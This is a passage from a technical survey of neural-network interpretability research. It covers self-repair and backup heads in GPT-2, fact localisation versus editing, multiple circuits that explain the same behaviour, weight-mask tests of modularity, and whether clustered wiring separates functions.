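Wang and colleagues then disabled all three name movers at once, using mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although removing these heads should have ruined the answer. They searched the ablated model for heads that directly affected the output, found new ones, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and two had attended more to the subject.

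A small loss after removing a part doesn't show that the part is idle. Suppose a name mover adds 3 points to Mary's score, and a backup adds 2.8 points only when the name mover is removed. Removing the name mover then lowers the score by just 0.2 points, and removing only the backup changes nothing because the name mover still works. Removing heads one at a time could therefore lead someone to conclude that neither matters, although removing both lowers the score by 3 points. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem for parallel components, which is to start from a run on a corrupted input and restore one component at a time. Restoring either head would then bring back the answer. However, this method misses most of a chain in which every step is necessary, while ablation works well on such chains.

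In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the name movers and their backups together. On their sentences, removing only the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also showed that the backups compensate for the missing name movers. When the name movers were removed, the backups' direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57 points.

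This suggests finding backups by measuring the effect of removing each head before and after removing the name movers, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the backups.

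The method needs a known set of primary heads to start from, and the evidence for it is weaker beyond this circuit. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with directly measured repair in twelve further tests. The two agreed better than chance in eleven, but the average agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In eight other models, the heads that the method selected completed a known circuit better than random heads, but they beat the model's next-best heads of the same type, a harder test, in only five.

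Even with its backup heads, the GPT-2 circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that it keeps 87% of the logit difference when they disable all the heads outside it, so it is largely sufficient. But a complete circuit should also respond as the whole model does when more heads are removed. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09 points between their logit differences, nearly as large as the original difference.

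### How common self-repair is

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so should lead it to develop backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect*, where they found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

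Researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, removed one layer at a time, and compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the answer's score with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score falls when the layer is removed and later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that use its output. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more, and in the middle of the network such responses made up for about 70% of the loss.

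*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended this to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. It defines self-repair as the change in the right word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For many heads in later layers, self-repair was positive on average, but it varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the right word scored higher without the head.

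Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that the repair is incomplete. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an ablation study should usually still find them, even if it underestimates their importance. Borderline components are more likely to be missed, and on some narrow sets of inputs the repair is complete.

### Backups, brakes and rescaling

Layer normalisation causes part of the repair, without any other component taking over. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, this step divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the scores. This changes the existing score by (S/S′ − 1) times its original value. In an invented example with a score of 15 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, this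 adds 0.3 points, which would offset more than half of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that layer normalisation accounts for around 30% of self-repair, though elsewhere they give the figure as a share of the removed head's direct effect. Normalisation explains less in GPT-2's name circuit. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisor fixed, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their growth in importance.

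Another part of the repair comes from late MLP blocks. McGrath and colleagues found that these blocks often lower the score of the leading answer, and lower it less when the layer that promoted the answer is removed. If a head adds 1 point and a later block responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to small numbers of neurons, which differ from one text to another.

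Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was present all along. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they weakened it by degrees and then reversed it, while measuring how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict. Their formula for a component's contribution is

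E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal, equal to 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal has gone. The constants "own" and γ are fixed for each component, apart from a small adjustment for whether the statement is true or false. A component that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so their contribution grew as the signal weakened. The same was true of seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2's name circuit.

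This is good evidence against an emergency switch, at least on this one task, but a negative slope could mean either a brake or a backup. A component with own = 0 and γ = −2 is a brake, because it subtracts 2 points in the intact model and does nothing once the signal has gone. If own is 3 instead, the component adds 1 point in the intact model and 3 once the signal has gone, so it is a backup that does the same job as the removed part and does more of it after the removal. GPT-2's backups, taken together, behave like the second component, since their contribution was positive before the damage and roughly tripled after it. They are real substitutes, but the usual word for them, "dormant", is misleading because they were already contributing in the intact model.

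Both processes can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one after another. With each removal, the backup heads contributed more, while the heads that suppress copied words weakened until they had almost no effect. A developer trying to remove the function would also have to remove the backups, because they are second copies of it, whereas the suppressing heads can't perform it themselves.

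### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in changing it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, could complete correctly.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. For example, a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" may assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If restoring certain layers brings back most of the probability, those layers carry the fact.

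Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at nine different layers with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Edits were generally no more successful in the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, where ROME's designers apply it by default, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success across all the edits, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

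ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there is little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer alone then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit to another layer can override the stored version. On this view, tracing correctly shows where information about the fact passes through the model, but that need not be where changing the weights has the most effect. The experiments tested whole layers on short factual prompts in two older models, so they don't show that location is useless for smaller parts or other skills. They do show that a successful edit is poor evidence that the model stored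 the fact in the edited part.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

More than one circuit may also pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

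Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, since XOR can be built in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Each circuit allowed about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

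They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons whose values matched its intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing those neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. Two candidate algorithms passed this test, with 159 perfect matches in total.

These counts treat two circuits as different even if they differ by a single connection, so they overstate the number of distinct explanations. But the problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so this problem might be less severe in them than in a network that computes only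 XOR.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of a model that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the model scores its top answer well above the others, the small difference in output doesn't change the prediction.

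Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for such alternatives in three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One question was who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King. The answer is Scar, and finding it requires the intermediate answer, Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

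Yavuz next tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. The study is a pilot and considers only alternatives within the selected neurons, so there could be many more outside them.

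The alternative circuits might still be different descriptions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study in which structurally different circuits implemented the same computation. The paper tested its own alternative circuits for this and found that they were not interchangeable.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a model may need only one circuit that works, but removing a dangerous skill requires removing every circuit that can produce it.

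## Weight masks: whether a subnetwork is sufficient, exclusive and reused

Trying every subset of a network's parts, as Yavuz did with groups of 12 neurons, quickly becomes impossible, because a network with N weights has 2^N subnetworks. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used training to search instead. They took a network already trained on a task and trained a weight mask for it, a pattern of zeros and ones that keeps some weights and deletes the others. They aimed to find a subnetwork that could do one chosen subtask with as few weights as possible.

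They masked weights instead of neurons because two computations can pass through the same neuron without sharing anything else. A neuron used in both addition and multiplication may only carry signals, while separate weights perform each operation.

### Training a mask on a frozen network

Csordás and colleagues first trained the network on the whole task until it was nearly perfect, then froze its weights. They gave each weight wᵢ a learnable number lᵢ, called a logit, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

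P(bᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

A logit of 2 means an 88% chance of keeping the weight, and a logit of −1 means 27%. At every training step, a random draw sets each bᵢ to 0 or 1, and the network runs with the weights

w′ᵢ = wᵢ × bᵢ

Training changes only the logits, so as to minimise

L(w′) + α Σ lᵢ

where L is the error on the subtask, for example on addition problems only. The second term pulls every logit down with the same force α. A weight survives only if losing it would raise the error enough to push its logit back up. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half.

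Each bᵢ has to be 0 or 1 because a mask with values in between could rescale the weights and so change what the network does. If α is too small, the masks keep weights the subtasks don't need, and two subtasks seem to share more than they do. If α is too large, the masks remove weights the subtasks do need. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the whole task, raised α until accuracy began to drop, and then lowered α slightly. To check that the masks were stable, they trained two masks for the same subtask on the same image network. The masks' intersection over union (the weights both kept as a share of the weights either kept) was 93%.

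### A network that learned addition twice

A mask allows three tests. Running the kept subnetwork alone tests whether it is sufficient for its subtask. To test whether it is exclusive, the experimenter inverts the mask, which deletes the weights it had kept. The rest of the network should fail at that subtask and still do the other one. If the network must perform the same operation in two places, the masks found for each should overlap, which would show reuse.

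Csordás and colleagues tested two kinds of network on two tasks. One was a feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, and the other was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps. In the first task, the network had to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input selected the operation. In the second task, the network had to calculate two sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. An engineer would build one adder and use it for both sums. To make this sharing possible in the feedforward network, the researchers gave it one pair of numbers at a time.

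Every mask passed the sufficiency test, with 100% accuracy on its own subtask. The inverted masks gave these accuracies, averaged over ten training runs, where guessing would give about 1%:

| Weights deleted | Feedforward: same subtask | Feedforward: other subtask | LSTM: same subtask | LSTM: other subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for addition | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Those for multiplication | 17 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
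| Those for a + b | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Those for c + d | 21 | 92 | 2 | 99 |

Good engineering would reuse weights for the same operation and separate them for different ones, and the results are nearly the reverse. Deleting the weights for either addition or multiplication badly damaged the other, especially in the LSTM. For the two sums, the network learned addition twice, in parts so separate that deleting one hardly affected the other. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

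They still credit these networks with some specialisation, because the masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. The addition subnetwork also got only 0% to 3% of multiplications right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty removes any weight addition doesn't need, and losing a few essential weights is enough to ruin multiplication.

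The lack of reuse is better established. To check that their method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, which made the two sums identical for the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. In another test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled, with a new shuffle for each task. A new first layer could undo each shuffle, so all later layers could have stayed the same. The network reused less than 20% of its earlier weights while unused weights were available, and shared more only when a layer was full. When the experimenters set the masks to favour old weights from the start, sharing in the later layers rose considerably. Reuse was therefore possible, but training did not lead to it by default.

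Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the difficulty. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to bring c and d into the format it uses for a and b, and then send each sum to its own output. An ordinary network has to do this with the same weights that transform the data, so learning a second adder may be easier.

The hidden layers also contained spare copies. When the experimenters deleted the hidden-layer weights for one sum but left the input and output layers intact, accuracy stayed at around 90% on both sums. When they also trimmed the input and output layers to the weights that the full task needs, the feedforward network got only 7% of the affected sums right. They could not explain the difference. The clean separation in the table therefore depends partly on cutting the connections to the spare copies. Similarly, the name movers in GPT-2 looked dispensable until researchers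 removed their backups too.

### Commands and pictures

Reuse matters most when a network has to process a new combination of elements it has already learned. Csordás and colleagues studied this with SCAN, a dataset in which networks translate commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". Networks trained on "jump" only on its own usually fail at "jump twice", even if they have learned "walk twice". They may have had too few examples, or they may lack a general rule for "twice".

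To separate these explanations, they trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of command, so that neither lacked examples. They then trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only alone, and tested the subnetworks on combinations with "jump". Accuracy fell sharply. If the networks had one rule for "twice", the masks should have kept it because "walk twice" needs it, and "jump twice" should still have worked. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had deleted almost half of the weights that lead to "JUMP", so the network must have used those weights only for combinations. Networks with masks trained on easy algebra, calculus and sorting problems also did worse on hard problems of the same kind.

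These results show that the networks had weights for particular combinations, but they are less conclusive about whether the networks also had general rules. The penalty favours the smallest subnetwork that works. If a network had both a general method and a shortcut that solved the easy problems well enough, the mask would keep the shortcut and delete the general method.

For image recognition, Csordás and colleagues used ten classes of images and trained each mask on nine of them. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a simple network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper one. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network often misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three tend to appear against a blue background.

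The size of these drops may exaggerate how much of the network belongs to one class. On a ship image, a lower "airplane" score means a smaller error, so a mask trained without airplane images can reduce its error by deleting weights that raise that score. Csordás and colleagues protected the final connections to the missing class, but training could still delete earlier weights. Some of the drops may therefore come from mask training suppressing the missing class.

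### Tasks built from two subroutines

In these experiments, each subtask was a whole problem by itself. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) instead looked for parts of a network that do one step of a problem. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four pictures of shapes. For example, three pictures might show one shape inside another and touching it, while the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task by checking "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the answers, or by comparing each picture with a single stored template.

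Lepori and colleagues trained a mask for one subroutine, say "inside", with a variant of the method that gradually hardens the mask instead of using random draws. They then tested the subnetwork and the rest of the network on two sets of problems, one where the odd picture broke only the "inside" rule and one where it broke only the "touching" rule. If the network has separate parts, the subnetwork should do better on the first set and the rest of the network on the second. If the network has only a template, neither should do better on one set than on the other.

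The pictures gave three tasks, which paired up "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. Two language tasks used sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, or a word such as "themselves" with the noun it refers to. The table counts the subroutines for which the difference in accuracy was statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Network | Subnetwork better at its own subroutine | Rest of network better at the other |
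|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (images) | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Wide ResNet50 (images) | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| BERT-Small (language) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

A fourth design, the vision transformer, did not learn any of the tasks well enough to test. A double dissociation requires both subroutines of a task to pass the ablation test. Both passed in only two of the eight combinations of network and task, "inside" with number in ResNet50 and the pronoun task in BERT-Small. Each task had only three training runs, so the tests may have missed some real effects. Lepori and colleagues think that in the task combining "touching" with number, ResNet50 handles "touching" in a small separate part and number more diffusely.

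They also compared the masks in one ResNet50 that had learned "inside" and number together. Three masks for "inside" were nearly identical, with an overlap of at least 0.96 in every layer. Three masks for number overlapped by only 0.13 to 0.52, so this network probably had several subnetworks that could count. The weights common to all the "inside" masks overlapped even less with those common to all the number masks, by 0.03 to 0.32.

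BERT models pretrained on ordinary text separated the subroutines more consistently than models trained only on the task, although two of the three pretrained models never learned one of the four language datasets. Pretraining ResNet50 on unlabelled pictures from the tasks had no clear benefit. Pretraining on broad data may encourage a network to develop reusable parts, such as a detector for plural nouns, but this comparison doesn't test reuse, and the language and vision models differed as much in pretraining method as in kind of data.

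### Finding a function or building one

Deleting weights can create a function that the network never had. Suppose a neuron has the random weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −1.3. Deleting the two negative weights leaves a neuron that its first and third inputs activate, while deleting the two positive ones leaves a neuron that its second and fourth inputs suppress. A network with millions of weights offers a huge number of such choices. Lepori and colleagues cite Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), who found subnetworks that performed well inside networks with random weights.

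Engineers deliberately train masks to give a network new skills. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) lists several methods that store different skills in one network as different masks. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains masks on the frozen weights of models that process images and text, as an alternative to changing the weights. A successful mask could therefore reflect what the network had already learned or what the mask training added. Methods that search for a function by learning a rotation of a layer's activations carry the same risk.

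How much a mask can add depends on the task. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, trained masks and a small output layer on BERT, and repeated this after resetting parts of the model to random values. These are the scores out of 100:

| Task | Pretrained BERT | Random layers, original word vectors | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
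| Finding which words depend on which | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Recognising names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Masks on random layers score nearly 88 for parts of speech, so BERT's score of 93 is weak evidence about its layers. The dependency score is much better evidence because random layers reach only 54, though the two results would look equally convincing without this control.

Lepori and colleagues applied the same kind of control to their own results by training masks on random versions of ResNet50 and BERT-Small. The random networks did about as well as the trained ones on the sufficiency test, and the difference was statistically insignificant for all six ResNet50 subroutines and one of the four in BERT-Small. Finding a subnetwork that can compute "inside" is therefore not by itself evidence that the original network had a part for it.

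The ablation results were more robust, with significant differences for seven of the ten subroutines. The other three were those where the trained ResNet50 had shown no clear effect. After ablation, the random ResNet50 networks performed at chance on both sets of problems. The random BERT models often did better on the subroutine that ablation should have removed, which is the opposite of what we would expect from ablating a module.

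The ablation test is less likely to mislead because mask training selects the kept weights for doing "inside", but doesn't select the remaining weights for any task. If the remaining weights can still do "touching", the network must have learned to do it in its original training.

The random-network control still has gaps. For each subroutine, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings of the mask training and chose the one that gave the largest difference after ablation on a separate set of problems. They used the same settings for the random networks instead of searching again. A random network also can't do either subroutine, so there is no other ability for ablation to leave intact. A stricter control would be a network trained only on "touching". If mask training could produce an equally good "inside" subnetwork there, this would show how well it can build one from weights that serve another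 purpose.

Csordás and colleagues checked for the same problem by applying a finished mask to only the early or only the late layers and leaving the others whole. If the mask had built a new way of doing the task, the masked layers would probably send signals that the original layers couldn't use. Accuracy dropped only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network on the two sums, possibly because the mask had cut some of its spare pathways in half. A smaller version of this network passed the test. This is fairly good evidence that their masks mostly selected computations that already existed, at least when the mask's subtask was part of what the network had learned.

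That condition matters because some studies train masks on problems the whole network cannot solve. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate English sentences into Japanese. In its training data, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "broke a cup on the table". When such a phrase described the subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup", the whole network translated none of the test sentences correctly, while a subnetwork translated 57% correctly. For phrases describing indirect objects, accuracy rose from 47% in the whole network to 91% in a subnetwork.

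Kumon and Yanaka take this as a sign that part of the network had learned a solution that the whole network did not use. But they trained the masks on other sentences with the same new structure, so the masks may have learned some of the solution. For the subject sentences, where the network started from zero, the result is hard to interpret without comparing it to masks trained the same way on a random network.

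### Masks in language models

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested reuse in a transformer with 58 million parameters that performs ten operations on strings, such as copying, repeating and reversing. They masked neuron activations instead of weights and used mean ablation outside the mask. They first tested the method on four small transformers compiled from known programs, where it correctly identified every neuron in the circuits.

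In the trained model, the circuit for repeating a string could also copy one with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit could not repeat. The copying circuit was the smallest and lay largely within the others, as expected if they reused it. However, overlap was a poor guide to shared function. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last items and shifting its items had some of the highest overlaps, 0.36 to 0.42, yet the swapping circuit reversed only 27% of strings correctly. Most other pairs overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. Two random masks the size of the largest circuit, which kept 39% of the activations, would overlap by 0.24, and smaller random masks would overlap less.

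Researchers have since applied masks to many other models, including speech transformers in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026). Few of these studies use a test as demanding as the inverted mask. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) prunes Llama-3-8B into versions with different personalities. These versions keep nearly all of the model's general ability, scoring 36.9% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 37.8% for the full model. Each subnetwork is therefore hardly a module for a personality, because it contains most of what the model can do.

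Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, built all these requirements into the training objective. In four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, they trained a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons for each combination of a fact and a question format, such as an open question or multiple choice. The objective rewards a mask if removing its components makes the model fail at that combination, and if restoring their activations brings the answer back after the subject of the question is hidden. It penalises harm to the model's answers about other facts in the same format and about the same fact in other formats.

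Elhelo and colleagues tested one seven-billion-parameter model on questions about countries' official languages, with phrasings they had not used in training. Removing the components lowered accuracy on the target by 29 to 89%, and by at most 8% elsewhere. Restoring them recovered 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy. The masks for different formats were almost completely separate, even when the training didn't require them to be. The model seems to store or retrieve the same fact separately for each format, much as the smaller networks learned addition twice.

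The objective favours this result because it penalises a mask for including any component that several formats share. The large drops show that each format needs some components of its own, but the formats may also rely on shared components that the penalty kept out of the masks.

Elhelo and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on masks. They followed two other models through training and recorded when each fact became available in each format. If all formats drew on one store, a model that could recall a fact in one format should also recall it in every other format the model had mastered. The smaller model failed to do so in 47.9% of cases and the larger one in 50.3%.

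A fact is harder to remove when a model uses separate components for each format. In another model from the same study, ablating the components for one format lowered accuracy on questions about landmark locations by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly. When it reasoned step by step first, accuracy fell by only 12 to 30%, apparently because the reasoning used components that serve other formats.

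## Clustered and sparse connections: whether wiring separates functions

A researcher has to choose a subtask before training a weight mask, and nobody can list every subtask that a large network performs. Researchers can instead look only at the connections. If a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups, each group may have its own function. Such a network would be nearly decomposable in Herbert Simon's sense, and a researcher could find its parts without running it. Wiring could also give developers some control, because limiting which neurons connect is much easier than specifying what each neuron should do. Both uses depend on how closely the groups found in the wiring match the network's functions.

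### Groups in the wiring of trained networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each weight is a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value. They divided the neurons into 12 groups, X₁ to X₁₂, and scored the division with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group Xᵢ. The group's volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the link strengths at each of its neurons, so a link inside the group counts twice. For example, a group whose internal links total 4 and whose outgoing links total 2 has a volume of 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 and adds 2/10 = 0.2 to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by 12, the number of groups, gives the average share of a group's volume that comes from outgoing links.

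A large network has too many possible divisions to check them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method calculates a few coordinates for each neuron from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. Strongly linked neurons get similar coordinates, and the method groups neurons whose coordinates are close.

Any network with uneven weights can be cut along its weak links, even if the weights are random. Filan and colleagues therefore also clustered copies of each network, usually 50, with the weights shuffled within each layer. They trained image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. All 20 networks trained with no penalty on the weights had a lower n-cut than any of their shuffled copies, both before and after 90% of the weights were pruned. Six well-known image models trained by others also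 had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies.

These results are statistically clear, but the n-cuts also show how far the groups are from being separate. This table converts some of them into the average share of link strength that leaves a group:

| Network | Trained (%) | Shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 83.5 | 84.7 |
| Clothing, with dropout and pruning | 67.6 | 76.1 |
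| VGG-16 | 65.0 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2 | 24.5 |

In the digit network, training reduced the share by about one percentage point. The groups in Inception-V3 are much more clearly separated, but so are those in its shuffled copies, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches.

Many networks, however, were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. These included most of the small convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same filters at every position, and all the digit and clothing networks trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the weights to the error. After pruning, the digit networks with this penalty had an average n-cut of 10.06, compared with 2.72 for their shuffled copies, so they were far less clustered than chance would make them. When Filan and colleagues looked for two groups instead of 12,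 none of the 40 networks they tested passed.

The clustering that did appear seems to come from learning. Networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels could not learn the labels, and were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. Ten networks trained without dropout on only 3,000 random images memorised all the labels, and all ten became clustered.

Clustering also depended on the task. Some networks had to add two different digits shown side by side, which allows each half to be processed separately. Their clustering exceeded that of their shuffled copies by a wider margin than in networks that saw two examples of the same digit. Networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines were less clustered than networks trained on one of those kinds of picture alone and more clustered than networks trained on the other. Filan and colleagues had expected the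 mixture to produce extra clustering, with different regions handling different kinds of picture.

Filan and colleagues examined only the weights and did not test what the groups do. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested this by comparing clusters with random groups of neurons. It measured each group's importance (how much the network's performance depends on it) and coherence (how consistently its neurons respond to the same features of the input). Hod and colleagues found important and coherent groups even when they clustered neurons by weights alone, so wiring carries some information about function. However, a group can matter more than a random one without having a function of its own, as with the heads and MLP blocks that Li and Subramani removed.

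### Two subnetworks with few links between them

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tests whether wiring causes specialisation by fixing the wiring before training. Each recurrent network consisted of two densely connected subnetworks of 25 neurons. Each subnetwork received a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and the other even. The subnetworks could do this by each recognising its own digit and sending the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

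There are 625 possible links in each direction between the subnetworks. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of these that existed, which also sets a standard measure of structural modularity:

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible link exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the links disappear. They measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing.** They froze the trained network and trained another small network to name a digit from the activity of one subnetwork. A specialised subnetwork should reveal its own digit but not the other.
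- **Ablation.** They trained a readout to name the digits from both subnetworks together, then blanked out one subnetwork. In a specialised network, this should ruin recognition of one digit and spare the other.
- **Correlation.** They held one digit fixed, varied the other and measured how similar a subnetwork's activity remained. A specialised subnetwork should change little when only the other digit changes.

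For each method, they rescaled the scores so that 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, then subtracted each subnetwork's score for the second digit from its score for the first. The network's specialisation is half the gap between the two differences. If each subnetwork scores 0.9 for its own digit and 0.7 for the other, the differences are 0.2 and −0.2, so the specialisation is 0.2.

All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. By the formula, a Q of 0.4 allows about 69 links in each direction, while a Q of 0.49 allows about six. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the study, used subnetworks of 100 neurons and partly different measures. Two of its three measures began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible links existed.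 A network whose wiring looks highly modular can therefore have parts that are hardly specialised, even on a task designed to be easy to divide.

The measures mainly reflect what information a subnetwork holds, which can differ from what it does. If one subnetwork recognises a 7 and sends the answer to the other, a probe can find the 7 in both. The experiment is therefore better evidence against encapsulation than against a division of labour. Béna and Goodman's measurements over time support this reading. In some networks, they let the subnetworks communicate only from a certain step onwards. Specialisation was high until that step and, in networks with many links, collapsed as soon as communication began. Measuring only the final step would therefore miss the earlier separation.

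Specialisation also depended on conditions other than sparse links. It disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, because knowing one then reveals much about the other. When both subnetworks received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and specialisation appeared only once a subnetwork was too small to recognise both digits alone. With separate outputs, one subnetwork often made the final decision while the other supplied information. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this could also count as specialisation, although their measures do not detect it.

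### A penalty on connections between clusters

Links can also be removed gradually, by making them costly during training. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into four clusters and paired each cluster with one on the other side. They defined clusterability as the share of the squared weights that stays within paired clusters:

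C = Σ (Wᵢⱼ² where i and j are in the same cluster) / Σ Wᵢⱼ²

With one weight of 3 inside a cluster and one weight of 1 between clusters, C is 9/10. Training then minimises

L = L_CE − λC

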